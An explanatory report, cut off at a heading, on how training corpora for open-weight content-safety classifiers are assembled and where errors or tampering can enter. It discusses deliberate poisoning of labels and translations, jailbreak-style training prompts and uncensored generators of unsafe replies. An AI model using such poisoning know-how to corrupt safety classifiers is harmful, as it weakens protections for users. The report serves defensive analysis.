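# Security of the data supply chain behind open-weight content safety classifiers

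## What is an open-weight safety classifier, and where does its training data come from?

An open-weight safety classifier is a machine-learning model that checks whether text or an image breaks a safety policy. Engineers usually call it a guard model. Anyone who accepts the licence terms can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, and run the model. Companies use guard models to block some requests before they reach a chatbot and some replies before they reach the user.

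A guard model learns to classify content from a large collection of labelled examples, some harmful and some harmless. Several parties usually contribute to the collection. People and language models write the examples, others label them, translate them and merge them with older sets, and a hosting site distributes the result. These contributors, the hosting site and the classifier's later users make up its data supply chain. A weakness anywhere along the chain can change what the classifier blocks. The collections are also hazardous in themselves, because much of their content is material the classifier is meant to catch.

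### What a guard model reads and returns

The design now in common use dates from December 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes further training a small general-purpose language model on one task. The model's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with guidelines for each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation itself, and the required answer format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. Messages and replies are judged separately because users mostly ask for information, while assistants mostly provide it. In the paper's example, the user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

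The one-word verdict is based on a probability. With the later Llama Guard 3, the operator can use the probability of the first word as a score and compare it with a threshold, according to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the model. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones.

Operators can put the classifier before the chatbot, after it, or in both places. According to NVIDIA's hosting page for Llama Guard 4, an input filter catches unsafe content early, while an output filter lets the chatbot try to answer a bad request well and censors the reply only if it is unsafe. The page also reports that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the refusal rate more. An output filter normally waits for the complete reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's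 Qwen team, describes a variant that checks the text as the chatbot produces it. It also adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe.

### Fixed categories and written policies

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train a traditional classifier by labeling thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. Because the classifier is never given the policy itself, changing the policy requires retraining.

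Newer guard models read a policy at the time of use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, takes a yes/no question about the content and returns the probability of "yes". Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* justifies this approach on the grounds that no single list of categories is correct everywhere, since the same content can be fine on a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Most open-weight safety models released in 2026 read a policy this way, according to Ponak in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, a post for ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open safety tools. Llama Guard falls in between, since it reads its categories from the input but was trained on examples labelled under one set of guidelines.

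The evidence suggests that a model which reads the policy still depends heavily on its training data. Mistral's researchers, in *Shieldstral* (2026), needed about 54.1 million training samples to make a small model adaptable. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat its policy-reading model. Ponak treats it as an open question how far any such model follows the supplied policy rather than habits acquired in training. A model can score well because its built-in judgement happens to match the operator's rules, then fail once the rules differ. The operator's omissions also matter, because under the scheme in *SingGuard* (2026), a risk that the active policy does not cover may be labelled "safe".

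### Counting the mistakes

In 1996, residents of Scunthorpe, in England, could not sign up for the internet service AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) retell the story in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* as a warning to people choosing filters today. The town's name was a false positive, a harmless item that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

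Suppose 10,000 messages reach a chatbot and 100 of them are harmful. The guard model has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 4%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 486 | 9,514 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 90 out of 486, or about 18.5%, so more than four flags in five fall on an innocent message. F1 comes to 0.31. The classifier is right about 95.9% of all messages, which sounds good until one notices that a program that flags nothing would be right about 99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out the general relation, where p is the share of harmful items:

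precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

As p shrinks, false positives come to make up most of the denominator. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 96% and an F1 of 0.93. Real test sets can be close to this balance. About 48% of the prompts were unsafe in the collection that Inan and colleagues split at random into training and evaluation parts. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic unless one also knows how common harmful messages are there.

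*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent reoffending, gives a bound that applies to any yes/no classifier. If 1% of cases are positive, at least half of the flags are correct only if the classifier's recall is at least 99 times its false positive rate. For the guard model in the example, the ratio is 22.5. To reach 99 with recall still at 90%, its false positive rate would have to drop from 4% to about 0.9%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) includes a similar calculation for detectors of AI-generated images. With one synthetic image in a hundred, a single detector had a precision of 57%, but a combination of several detectors had a precision of only 13% because its false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

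Published figures for real guard models are not obviously better than the invented ones. For Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text, NVIDIA lists a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%. If 1% of replies were harmful, those rates would give a precision of about 6%. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates are averages over thirteen harm categories. The false positive rate also depends on the test set. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists a rate for Llama Guard 3 of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, both of which contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

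An overall rate can also hide a group for whom the classifier works badly. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's published results for a classifier of child abuse images that is not open-weight. The classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups.

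All of these measures depend on which items count as harmful, and that differs between test sets. On the ToxicChat test, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 68.9 when prompts it labels controversial are treated as unsafe, and 82.8 when they are treated as safe. On the Aegis test, the same model scores higher when they are treated as unsafe, at 91.4 compared with 76.0.

### One record on its way to a classifier

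In an invented training record, a user asks, "How do I blow up forty balloons without getting dizzy?", an assistant recommends a hand pump, and the label is "safe". This is a borderline safe example, meaning it is harmless but worded like a harmful one. Developers include such examples to prevent over-blocking.

People can write the training questions, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes synthesis by language models as a standard alternative to human annotation. The Qwen team divided its policy into fine categories, collected a few seed prompts for each and had models write more. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, so that the classifier would not treat an ordinary verb as a sign of danger. The likely accidental error is that the generating model writes too few of these harmless prompts or makes them all alike. Whoever supplies the seeds or controls the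 generating model could also interfere deliberately.

A model then answers the question. Inan and colleagues used one of Meta's internal models to produce a mix of compliant and refusing replies. The Qwen team also wanted unsafe replies, which models with safety training rarely give, so it used base models, which lack that training. In the balloon example, a model might mistake "blow up" for a request about explosives and refuse to help. Anyone who had altered the answering model could slant its replies on purpose.

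The next step is to label the data. Inan and colleagues had Meta's in-house experts mark each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assign a category. The Qwen team had several of its own models vote, with a small hand-labelled set as a reference, and reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. That is good agreement, but among 1.19 million samples it leaves room for many wrong labels, and the team acknowledges that noise remained. A tired annotator might mark the balloon question unsafe. Related models with a shared blind spot might make the same mistake, and their agreement would hide it. An annotator with a motive, or someone with access to the labelling instructions, could also introduce the error deliberately.

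Translation is the step most likely to corrupt this record. The Qwen team machine-translated its material into 15 additional languages. If the translation model picks a verb that means "detonate", the sentence becomes a question about how to explode forty balloons but keeps its original label. The team screened for mixed languages, used a language model as a judge and had people review a random sample, which is more likely to catch frequent errors than rare ones. A dishonest translation supplier could change meanings in a language that none of the developers read.

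Another developer now merges the set with others. Mistral's researchers wrote a separate conversion for each public dataset, because some had only safe/unsafe flags and others had long lists of categories. An error in mapping one list to another mislabels a whole group of records at once, and the contributor of any source set could interfere with the data. *Shieldstral* reports that many public safety datasets contain incorrect labels. The researchers had a language model check the labels and removed the samples where its answer differed from the label. Such a filter might well discard the mistranslated balloon question, but it might also discard the sound original if the checking model misinterprets the same verb. The researchers also duplicated samples with the answer "yes" to balance the two classes, which can multiply any errors in those samples.

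A maintainer uploads the merged set to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The maintainer may upload the wrong version, or correct an error after others have copied the file. An intruder who takes over the maintainer's account could replace the file, and so could an insider at the host.

The next step is training, where the mix of safe and unsafe examples matters as well as the individual records. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model more permissive, and some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe. A developer can misjudge the mix in good faith, but someone with access to the training job or the finished weights could also change the model's behavior directly.

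Finally, a customer asks a party shop's chatbot about balloons in the language of the bad translation, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Losing one training record would rarely cause this, but losing thousands of similar ones could, because the classifier would have been trained on few harmless uses of the verb. The shop could also have caused the refusal by setting the classifier's threshold too low or wording its policy badly. The shop cannot identify the cause from the refusal alone, and sabotage by a competitor would look the same.

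### Ordinary error and three security risks

Most of what could go wrong with the balloon record is ordinary, unintentional labelling error. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. The two can look identical in the file, because a wrong label doesn't show whether it was deliberate. An attacker can choose which records to alter and target a behaviour that routine tests don't cover, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data. How much altered data an attacker would need has to be determined by experiment.

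Two other risks would remain even if every label were correct. First, someone has to generate harmful text to train the classifier, often using a model that has no safety training or has lost it. Second, publishing the resulting dataset makes it available to people who may want the harmful content itself. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and allied bodies (NSA, 2025) divides the risks slightly differently, into the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives). These categories centre on the reliability of the AI system and cover less of the harm that the data can cause outside it.

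### Open weights without open data

Open weights let others run, adapt and fine-tune a model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, distinguishes them from open-source AI because they come without the training code and dataset. They often also lack a full account of how the developer composed and cleaned the data, so an outsider cannot establish when or where a fault entered. The Initiative has a stake in the argument because it campaigns for fuller openness, but it is correct that the weights contain no readable list of the training records.

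Developers differ in what they release and on what terms. The Qwen team released its classifier's weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and published one test set, but described its 1.19 million training samples only in a report. Mistral released Shieldstral's weights under the same licence, with a detailed account of how it built the data. Llama Guard 3 is a gated release, meaning users must accept Meta's terms before downloading it. WildGuard's developers went further and published its training corpus, WildGuardMix, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reuses to train smaller classifiers. A WildGuard user who suspected a bad balloon record could therefore search the corpus for it, while a Llama Guard 4 user could only query the model and look at its output.

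## How are the training sets of open guard models built?

Meta trained the first Llama Guard in 2023 on about 10,500 conversations labelled by its own staff. HaloGuard 1.0, which appeared in July 2026, was trained on more than 1.2 million prompts, most of them written and checked by language models. Developers wanted guard models to work in more languages, recognise disguised requests, and allow harmless questions that sound dangerous. Paying people to write and label enough examples would have cost too much, so developers used language models for much of the work. The newer corpora still draw heavily on a few older ones, so the change is less complete than their sizes suggest.

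### A small corpus with human labels

The prompts in Llama Guard's dataset came from Anthropic's human preference data about harmlessness. Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation and had a Llama model write new replies. Meta's red team labelled the prompt-response pairs and removed badly formatted ones, leaving 13,997. A random quarter went into the evaluation set, and the remaining pairs, about 10,500, were used for training.

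The red team judged 6,769 of the prompts unsafe, and 3,915 of those were about criminal planning. Only 166 were about guns and illegal weapons, and 89 were about suicide and self-harm. After the random split, the model would have had about 67 self-harm prompts to learn from. The imbalance probably reflects what people had typed into Anthropic's models, since the recipe doesn't select prompts by category.

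The team also altered the examples so that the model would learn to use the category list in its input. In some examples, it deleted categories that the conversation did not violate. In others, it deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". It also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not learn a fixed link between a number and a harm. This training taught the model that a category could be missing from the list, but the examples never defined the same category in two different ways.

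Later versions of Llama Guard kept the earlier training data. According to Microsoft's page for Llama Guard 3, Meta reused the first model's English data, which the page describes as replies by Llama 2 and Llama 3 to Anthropic's prompts. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so some replies must be newer than the prompts. Meta then added human and synthetic data for new harm categories, seven more languages and tool use, where a model operates other software. For the version that handles images, Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* describes human-written prompts paired with images, and both acceptable and violating replies from Meta's own models.

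According to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, the training data for Llama Guard 4 combines data from the text and image versions of Llama Guard 3 with new prompts containing several images each and multilingual data, some written by expert annotators and the rest translated from English by Meta. The blend has roughly three text-only examples for every one with images. Some of the 2023 corpus therefore probably remains in the current one. These descriptions don't specify its share, which is likely to be small by count because the original corpus was so small. A second hosting page, NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*, gives the labelling method for the training data as "human" and lists the origin and labelling of the test data as undisclosed.

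### Two corpora that anyone can inspect

Meta did not publish any of this data, and other groups set out to build datasets that researchers could examine and reuse. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released WildGuardMix in June 2024. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *WildGuard* that open classifiers handled direct harmful requests reasonably well but missed many jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The WildGuardMix training set has 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with replies.

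About 87% of the items are synthetic. The team generated direct harmful prompts in 13 risk categories and had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts, some of which only look dangerous while others discuss a sensitive topic safely. It then rewrote both harmful and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks that real users had tried, so that the classifier could not treat the style itself as proof of harm. When the team trained a version without these jailbreak-style prompts, F1 on jailbreak-style test prompts dropped from 85.5 to 77.1.

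The remaining prompts came from people, with 9,491 taken from existing safety datasets and 1,888 from logs of real chatbot conversations. The logs make up only 2% of the training set, but leaving them out lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test made of real users' prompts. This suggests that generated prompts differ from real ones in ways that affect a classifier's performance. The paper acknowledges that its synthetic data may not match natural human input.

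OpenAI's moderation service labeled those 1,888 prompts, and the team did not audit the labels. In the paper's own comparison, the same service reached an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat, so some of the 944 log prompts marked harmless may well be harmful prompts that the service missed.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for the generated replies, and people checked a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on 92% of items about whether the prompt was harmful and on 95% about whether the reply was a refusal, but on only 82% about whether the reply was harmful. Some of the disagreement over harmful replies is probably a real difference in judgement rather than GPT-4 error, because the annotators also disagreed with each other. On the separate test set, where three people labelled every item, their agreement on harmful replies had a Fleiss kappa of 0.50 (0 means no better than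 chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

NVIDIA relied more on people for its corpus, Aegis 2.0. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) took prompts from four existing datasets, including one from Anthropic, and hired twelve annotators to label them. The corpus has 34,248 samples, about half of which are prompts without responses. At least three annotators labelled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. All twelve lived in the United States, and eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering.

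The paper reports 86,736 human annotations, which is too few for three per sample across the whole corpus. Without the 5,200 refusals that a language model wrote to fill a gap, the average is close to three per sample, so humans probably never labeled those refusals.

Annotators could choose "Other" for items that did not fit the category list and describe the problem in their own words. These descriptions exposed gaps in the taxonomy, and the team later sorted them into nine additional categories, including malware, manipulation and unauthorised advice. Annotators could also mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution".

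The main weakness of the scheme is that annotators labelled each conversation as a whole. If a user asked for something harmful and the assistant refused, the conversation counted as unsafe even though the reply was safe. NVIDIA therefore had three language models vote on the replies in unsafe conversations. In NVIDIA's tests, going back to whole-conversation labels cut F1 on WildGuard's test of replies from 75.3 to 51.1.

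However, the voting models still depended on the earlier corpus. NVIDIA chose the models and their instructions by how closely their verdicts matched WildGuard's, because WildGuard's licence ruled out using it directly. Some of the improvement on WildGuard's test may therefore come from adopting WildGuard's view of what counts as harm.

Ghosh and colleagues present decent evidence that a smaller, more carefully labelled corpus can train a classifier nearly as well as a larger one. A classifier trained on Aegis 2.0 averaged an F1 of 80.8 on four measures, compared with 82.8 for WildGuard, which was trained on more than twice as much data. Three of the four measures came from test sets close to WildGuard's training data, so the comparison if anything favoured WildGuard.

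The team notes that threats are underrepresented in the data, as is sexual content involving minors. It also notes that one model wrote every reply except the added refusals, and that the data is mainly English. WildGuardMix is also in English. NVIDIA's later *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* describes a guard model for nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Thai, trained on a newer dataset.

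### A million samples and a third label

Alibaba's Qwen team automated much more of the process in 2025. Some of its 1.19 million samples came from people, but models extended the seed prompts, voted on the labels and translated the text. To vary the vocabulary within a harm category, the team listed relevant words and had a model write a prompt around each one. The team also made matched pairs, such as an unsafe prompt about how to make a bomb and a safe one about how to make a cake. It collected the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, since an operator may need to check that text too.

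Chinese accounts for 26.6% of Qwen3Guard's safety training data, English for 21.9% and Korean for 9.9%. Thirteen named languages make up about 94% of the total. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* states that the classifier supports 119 languages and dialects, so for most of them it must depend largely on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. A buyer who needs one of the smaller languages can't tell from the number 119 how much safety data covers it.

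The most unusual part of the recipe is how the team found examples for its third label, "controversial". Neither the human annotators nor the generating models had produced many, because the category is vague by nature. The team worked as follows:

1. It divided the training data into two equal halves.
2. On the first half it trained two differently weighted models, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one judged more strictly than the other.
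3. Both models labelled the second half. Where their verdicts conflicted, the example became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Splitting the data in half matters because a model tends to repeat labels it saw in training, so its verdict on unseen examples is more informative. The team used the same kind of split again to correct wrong labels, this time with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher model.

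This procedure is cheap and works on any amount of data, but it changes the meaning of the label. The team's written policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or that people may disagree about. In the training data, the label marks examples that two Qwen models labeled differently. The two groups surely overlap, but content that divides people would still be labeled "safe" or "unsafe" if both models gave it the same label, and an operator who sends only controversial items to human review would not see it.

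### Teaching a classifier to read other people's policies

A classifier has to be trained on many policies to follow whatever policy an operator supplies. The simplest way to get different policies is to use existing datasets, since their categories differ.

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the gaming platform Roblox built its classifier. About 55% of the 384,233 training examples come from WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and replies with human labels in 14 harm categories. Other developers often convert such datasets to a common list of categories, but the Roblox team kept the original labels and gave the model each dataset's own definitions, so that it also learned from the differences between datasets. The team also added written reasons for many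 of the labels and varied the order of the reason, label and category.

The other 45% is new. One model used Roblox's policy to write requests that might break it, three more replied, and others judged the results. The policy has 25 categories, including some that general datasets rarely cover, such as soliciting donations and directing users off the platform. To check the judges, the team compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples that human experts had labelled. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 85.6 and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless examples.

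On a test of 2,872 examples that human experts labeled under Roblox's own rules, the finished classifier scored an F1 of 79.6. A version trained only on the public data scored 20.3, even though it received the same policy as input. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5 and WildGuard 15.1. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, because the public-data version also failed to produce any valid answers on another benchmark. The result still casts some doubt on the idea that a classifier can apply a new policy just by reading it, because the full model had trained on thousands of examples generated from the same policy used in the test.

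Adaptation seems to work better when the harms are familiar and only the definitions change. On ToxicChat, which was not among its training sources, the Roblox classifier scored 79.1, higher than all six models in the comparison. Without the generated data, it still scored 74.8. An operator with unusual rules will probably need its own examples, even if the classifier can read those rules.

Mistral followed a similar idea on a much larger scale with Shieldstral in 2026, for which it recast many public datasets as yes-or-no questions.

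### Writing the policy before the data

Developers at the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India built the training set for HaloGuard 1.0 by writing 46 policies and then generating records to fit them, whereas most of the developers described so far gathered or generated prompts first and then labeled them. Twenty-nine of the policies describe harmful areas, and 17 describe ordinary harmless ones, such as education, programming and daily life. Together they divide into 2,940 subcategories. The approach follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were also trained on data generated from written rules, but whose weights Anthropic has not released.

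Each harmful subcategory has a list of words it shares with legitimate uses and a list of the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily confuse with it. For arson, the second list includes fire investigation and fire science teaching. A model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic in similar words. The harmless prompt takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or clinical. Of the 1,259,451 records in the finished corpus, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17% are plainly harmless.

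This design sets the label before the text is written, which saves the cost of annotation but creates a different kind of error. If the generating model includes real harmful instructions in a supposedly harmless twin, the corpus will teach the classifier that those instructions are safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* identifies this risk and describes a second model that checks each record against the policy and rewrites those that don't match it. The team also keeps each prompt in the same data split as its twin and all its translations. Otherwise the classifier could do well on a test prompt by recognising a topic from training.

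The corpus depends on existing datasets as well as on the policies. Prompts written by language models tend to be too tidy, so the team had the generator imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of existing prompts. The examples it could imitate include 49,550 records from WildGuard and 30,006 from Aegis 2.0. Quirks in those two datasets could carry over into the style of the new one, although the policy determines the labels.

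#### Forty-six languages

HaloGuard's multilingual data at first included translations of only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The HaloGuard team then translated the harmless counterparts too, but the many safe translations diluted the English data and made the classifier miss more harmful English prompts. The team fixed this by capping how many records each language could contribute to a subcategory. The final training and evaluation sets together contain about 470,000 records in English and about 780,000 in other languages.

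Translation models also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Some refuse to translate harmful text, and an English keyword filter missed one refusal in Swahili, which entered the data with a harmless label. Another model repeated itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The team built filters for both faults. It also used a model to verify that harmful prompts kept their meaning, but in an Amharic trial this verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The team switched the verifier off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. This was reasonable given the trial, but it left those languages with few checks that could detect a change of meaning.

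The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 16.2% in European languages and Hebrew. The published breakdown has no row for the African languages.

The developers attribute the poor results in the two worst groups to a shortage of harmful examples, whose shares there are 28.7% and 30.1%. Their figures do not support this explanation very well, because the share is even lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and in the European group (26.7%), and both did far better. The team also reports that it held back more data in low-resource languages and lost more records there to refusals. Either might be the real cause, or the translations might be worse.

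By design, HaloGuard judges only users' prompts, not replies, and each translated record is in a single language. The training data only partly covers sentences that mix Hindi and English, which many people write.

### Harm in technical language

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers trained on general safety data can miss harmful requests in professional fields. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. A request for ways to hide a large haircut is a request for help with misstating risk, but a classifier trained only on the everyday meaning may let it pass. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, built a corpus for finance, medicine and law.

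The group started with terms rather than harms, collecting candidates from Wikipedia. It used a database to remove the names of people, organisations and countries, and had GPT-4o discard terms with no obvious link to harm. Three annotators reviewed the rest and kept 2,646. GPT-4o then wrote harmful and harmless prompts around these terms. The specialist part of the training set has 19,907 samples. Another 36,746 come from general sources, mostly older safety datasets, including Anthropic's and Aegis 2.0.

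Three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, labelled the data. The group chose different developers to reduce the chance that the models would share a misunderstanding, a risk that the Qwen team's voting did less to control. The group kept a sample only if at least two models chose exactly the same harm category, so it discarded prompts that all three called unsafe but placed in three different categories. This rule removed 4.8% of the generated specialist samples. It makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it may also remove the difficult cases from which a classifier would learn most.

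Human experts had a smaller role than the paper's phrase "expert-annotated" might suggest. Several members of Choi's team have worked in banking, and they checked the finance part of the test set, which is 964 of its 2,275 items. Their agreement with the models was very high, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies, but they were reviewing labels that the models had already assigned, which makes agreement easier. No doctor or lawyer checked the other two fields. Choi and colleagues infer from the finance result that the labels in those fields are reliable too, which is plausible but untested. One of their examples of a harmful prompt asks about arbitrage betting, which the team acknowledges is not always illegal, so a lawyer might have labelled the prompt differently.

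The specialist data helped on this test. The classifier's F1 on prompts was 93.3 with that data in the training set and 85.3 without it, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard. However, the same pipeline produced the training data and the test, so the advantage could be smaller on questions from real patients or bank customers. The corpus is only in English.

### The recipes side by side

The sizes in the table are not directly comparable. HaloGuard's total includes translations and altered copies of the same prompt, Shieldstral's includes duplicates, and the figures for Llama Guard and Aegis 2.0 include test examples.

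| Model or corpus | Date | Size | Origin of prompts | Labeller | Is the corpus public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 13,997 pairs | Anthropic's human-written data | Meta's red team | No |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 2024 and 2025 | Unknown | Earlier Llama Guard data, plus human-written, synthetic and translated prompts | People, according to NVIDIA's page for version 4 | No |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 86,759 | About 87% synthetic, the rest from older datasets and chat logs | Mainly GPT-4, with a human check of 500 items | Yes |
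| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | 34,248 | Four existing datasets | Twelve annotators, with three models for some replies | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Over 1.19 million | Seed prompts extended by models, plus some human data | Qwen models, checked against a small human-labelled set | No |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 2025 | 384,233 | About 55% public datasets, 45% generated from Roblox's policy | Original labels for public data, language models for the rest | The public sources are |
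| ExpGuard | 2026 | 56,653 | About 35% generated from technical terms, the rest from general sources | Three models from different developers | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | About 54.1 million | Many public datasets recast as questions | Original labels, checked by a language model | Many of the sources are |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 2026 | 1,259,451 | Generated from 46 written policies, in the style of existing prompts | Set by the policy before generation, then checked by a model | Unclear |

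## Who writes the harmful examples, and what does that risk?

A guard model that judges replies needs training on unsafe replies, which most current chatbots refuse to write. When Ghosh and colleagues built Aegis 2.0, newer models tended to refuse harmful requests or change the subject. Developers therefore use models without safety training, or train a model specifically to write unsafe text. This spares people some unpleasant work, but the generating model is itself a hazard, and gaps and patterns in its output can carry over into the corpus.

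### Models that don't refuse

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on examples of a chatbot misusing a code interpreter, a tool that lets it run programs. According to Microsoft's page, a language model wrote the requests and a model without safety tuning complied with them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists Qwen2.5-72B-Base among the base models the Qwen team used to generate unsafe replies.

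Ghosh and colleagues chose Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model. It complied with so many harmful requests that the team had to add refusals from a second model.

Other developers trained their own generators. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Salesforce built a separate generator for each of four severity levels. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a guard model that handles text and images, lists an internal 4-billion-parameter model trained to generate unsafe responses. Three general-purpose models wrote other responses, and the card doesn't give each model's share.

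Test sets need unsafe replies too. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems on a new benchmark. All the benchmark's harmful replies come from an "uncensored" open model, meaning one that someone has modified to stop it refusing.

### Securing the generator

A model trained to answer harmful requests will answer them for anyone who obtains a copy. NVIDIA's main model card calls its generator internal but does not describe who can use it or how the company protects it.

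A stolen 4-billion-parameter generator might not give a criminal much that is new, because anyone can already download base models and uncensored models. But a purpose-built generator could still be more useful than those public models. Yin and colleagues trained theirs because other ways of getting harmful replies gave them little control over severity.

The quality of the output is also uncertain. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the harmful claims in their replies were true, and Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether theirs were coherent, so some of this text is probably useless as instructions. Even so, it makes sense to guard the generator at least as closely as the dataset, because someone who steals the generator can produce more replies than the dataset contains.

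### Harms that the generator writes badly

If the generator can't write examples of a certain kind of harm, the classifier may never be trained on any. *ToxiGAN* (2026), a paper on enlarging small collections of toxic text, notes that safety training may keep language models from producing truly toxic samples even when instructed to. In its tests, examples written directly by language models improved classifiers less consistently than examples from its own method, in which a language model guides a separate generator. The paper also suggests that these guided examples can be as effective as real annotated data where real data is scarce. The weakness therefore seems to lie in particular generators rather than in synthetic text itself.

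A model that doesn't refuse to write toxic text may still write it unconvincingly. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) modified several open models to stop them refusing and had them rewrite harmless sentences as toxic ones. They then used the results to train a small model to turn toxic text into polite text. The small model scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency when trained on human-written toxic text, and between 0.322 and 0.459 when trained on the synthetic sets.

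Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow, repetitive vocabulary. One generator used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. Their figures support this explanation only in part:

- The largest losses, of 25% to 33%, all occurred when the generators started from negative reviews, and the team found that adding insults to these often distorted the meaning. When the generators started from the neutral sentences in the human dataset, the loss was only 5% to 11%.
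- One synthetic set had 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, but scored 0.338. Another had only 293 and scored 0.451.

The repetition is real but probably not the main cause of the losses. The experiment was also about rewriting, so it can't show how much a guard model would lose. The best evidence on that is still the drop in WildGuard's F1 on real users' prompts when its developers left out the chat logs.

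Yin and colleagues argue that existing guard models may also miss mildly harmful replies, because earlier ways of producing harmful examples gave almost no control over severity. They tested several models on 988 replies that experts had labelled by severity. The probability that a model gave to "unsafe" was only weakly related to how severe the reply was, and the models were overconfident about the less severe ones. Operators who use that probability as a score therefore can't rely on a higher threshold to let mild cases through while stopping the worst. Yin and colleagues report that adding severity levels to the training data improved detection.

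Some of the most serious topics have few examples for a different reason: people are reluctant to write about them. Waibl and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to write prompts about harm to minors by hand, and existing datasets had too few, so they took a larger share from the generator. Ghosh and colleagues found that WildGuardMix, which is mostly synthetic, represents child sexual abuse and suicide poorly. A developer who wants good coverage of these topics may have to rely more on generated text than for other topics, although mistakes in these examples are especially harmful.

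### The generator's style

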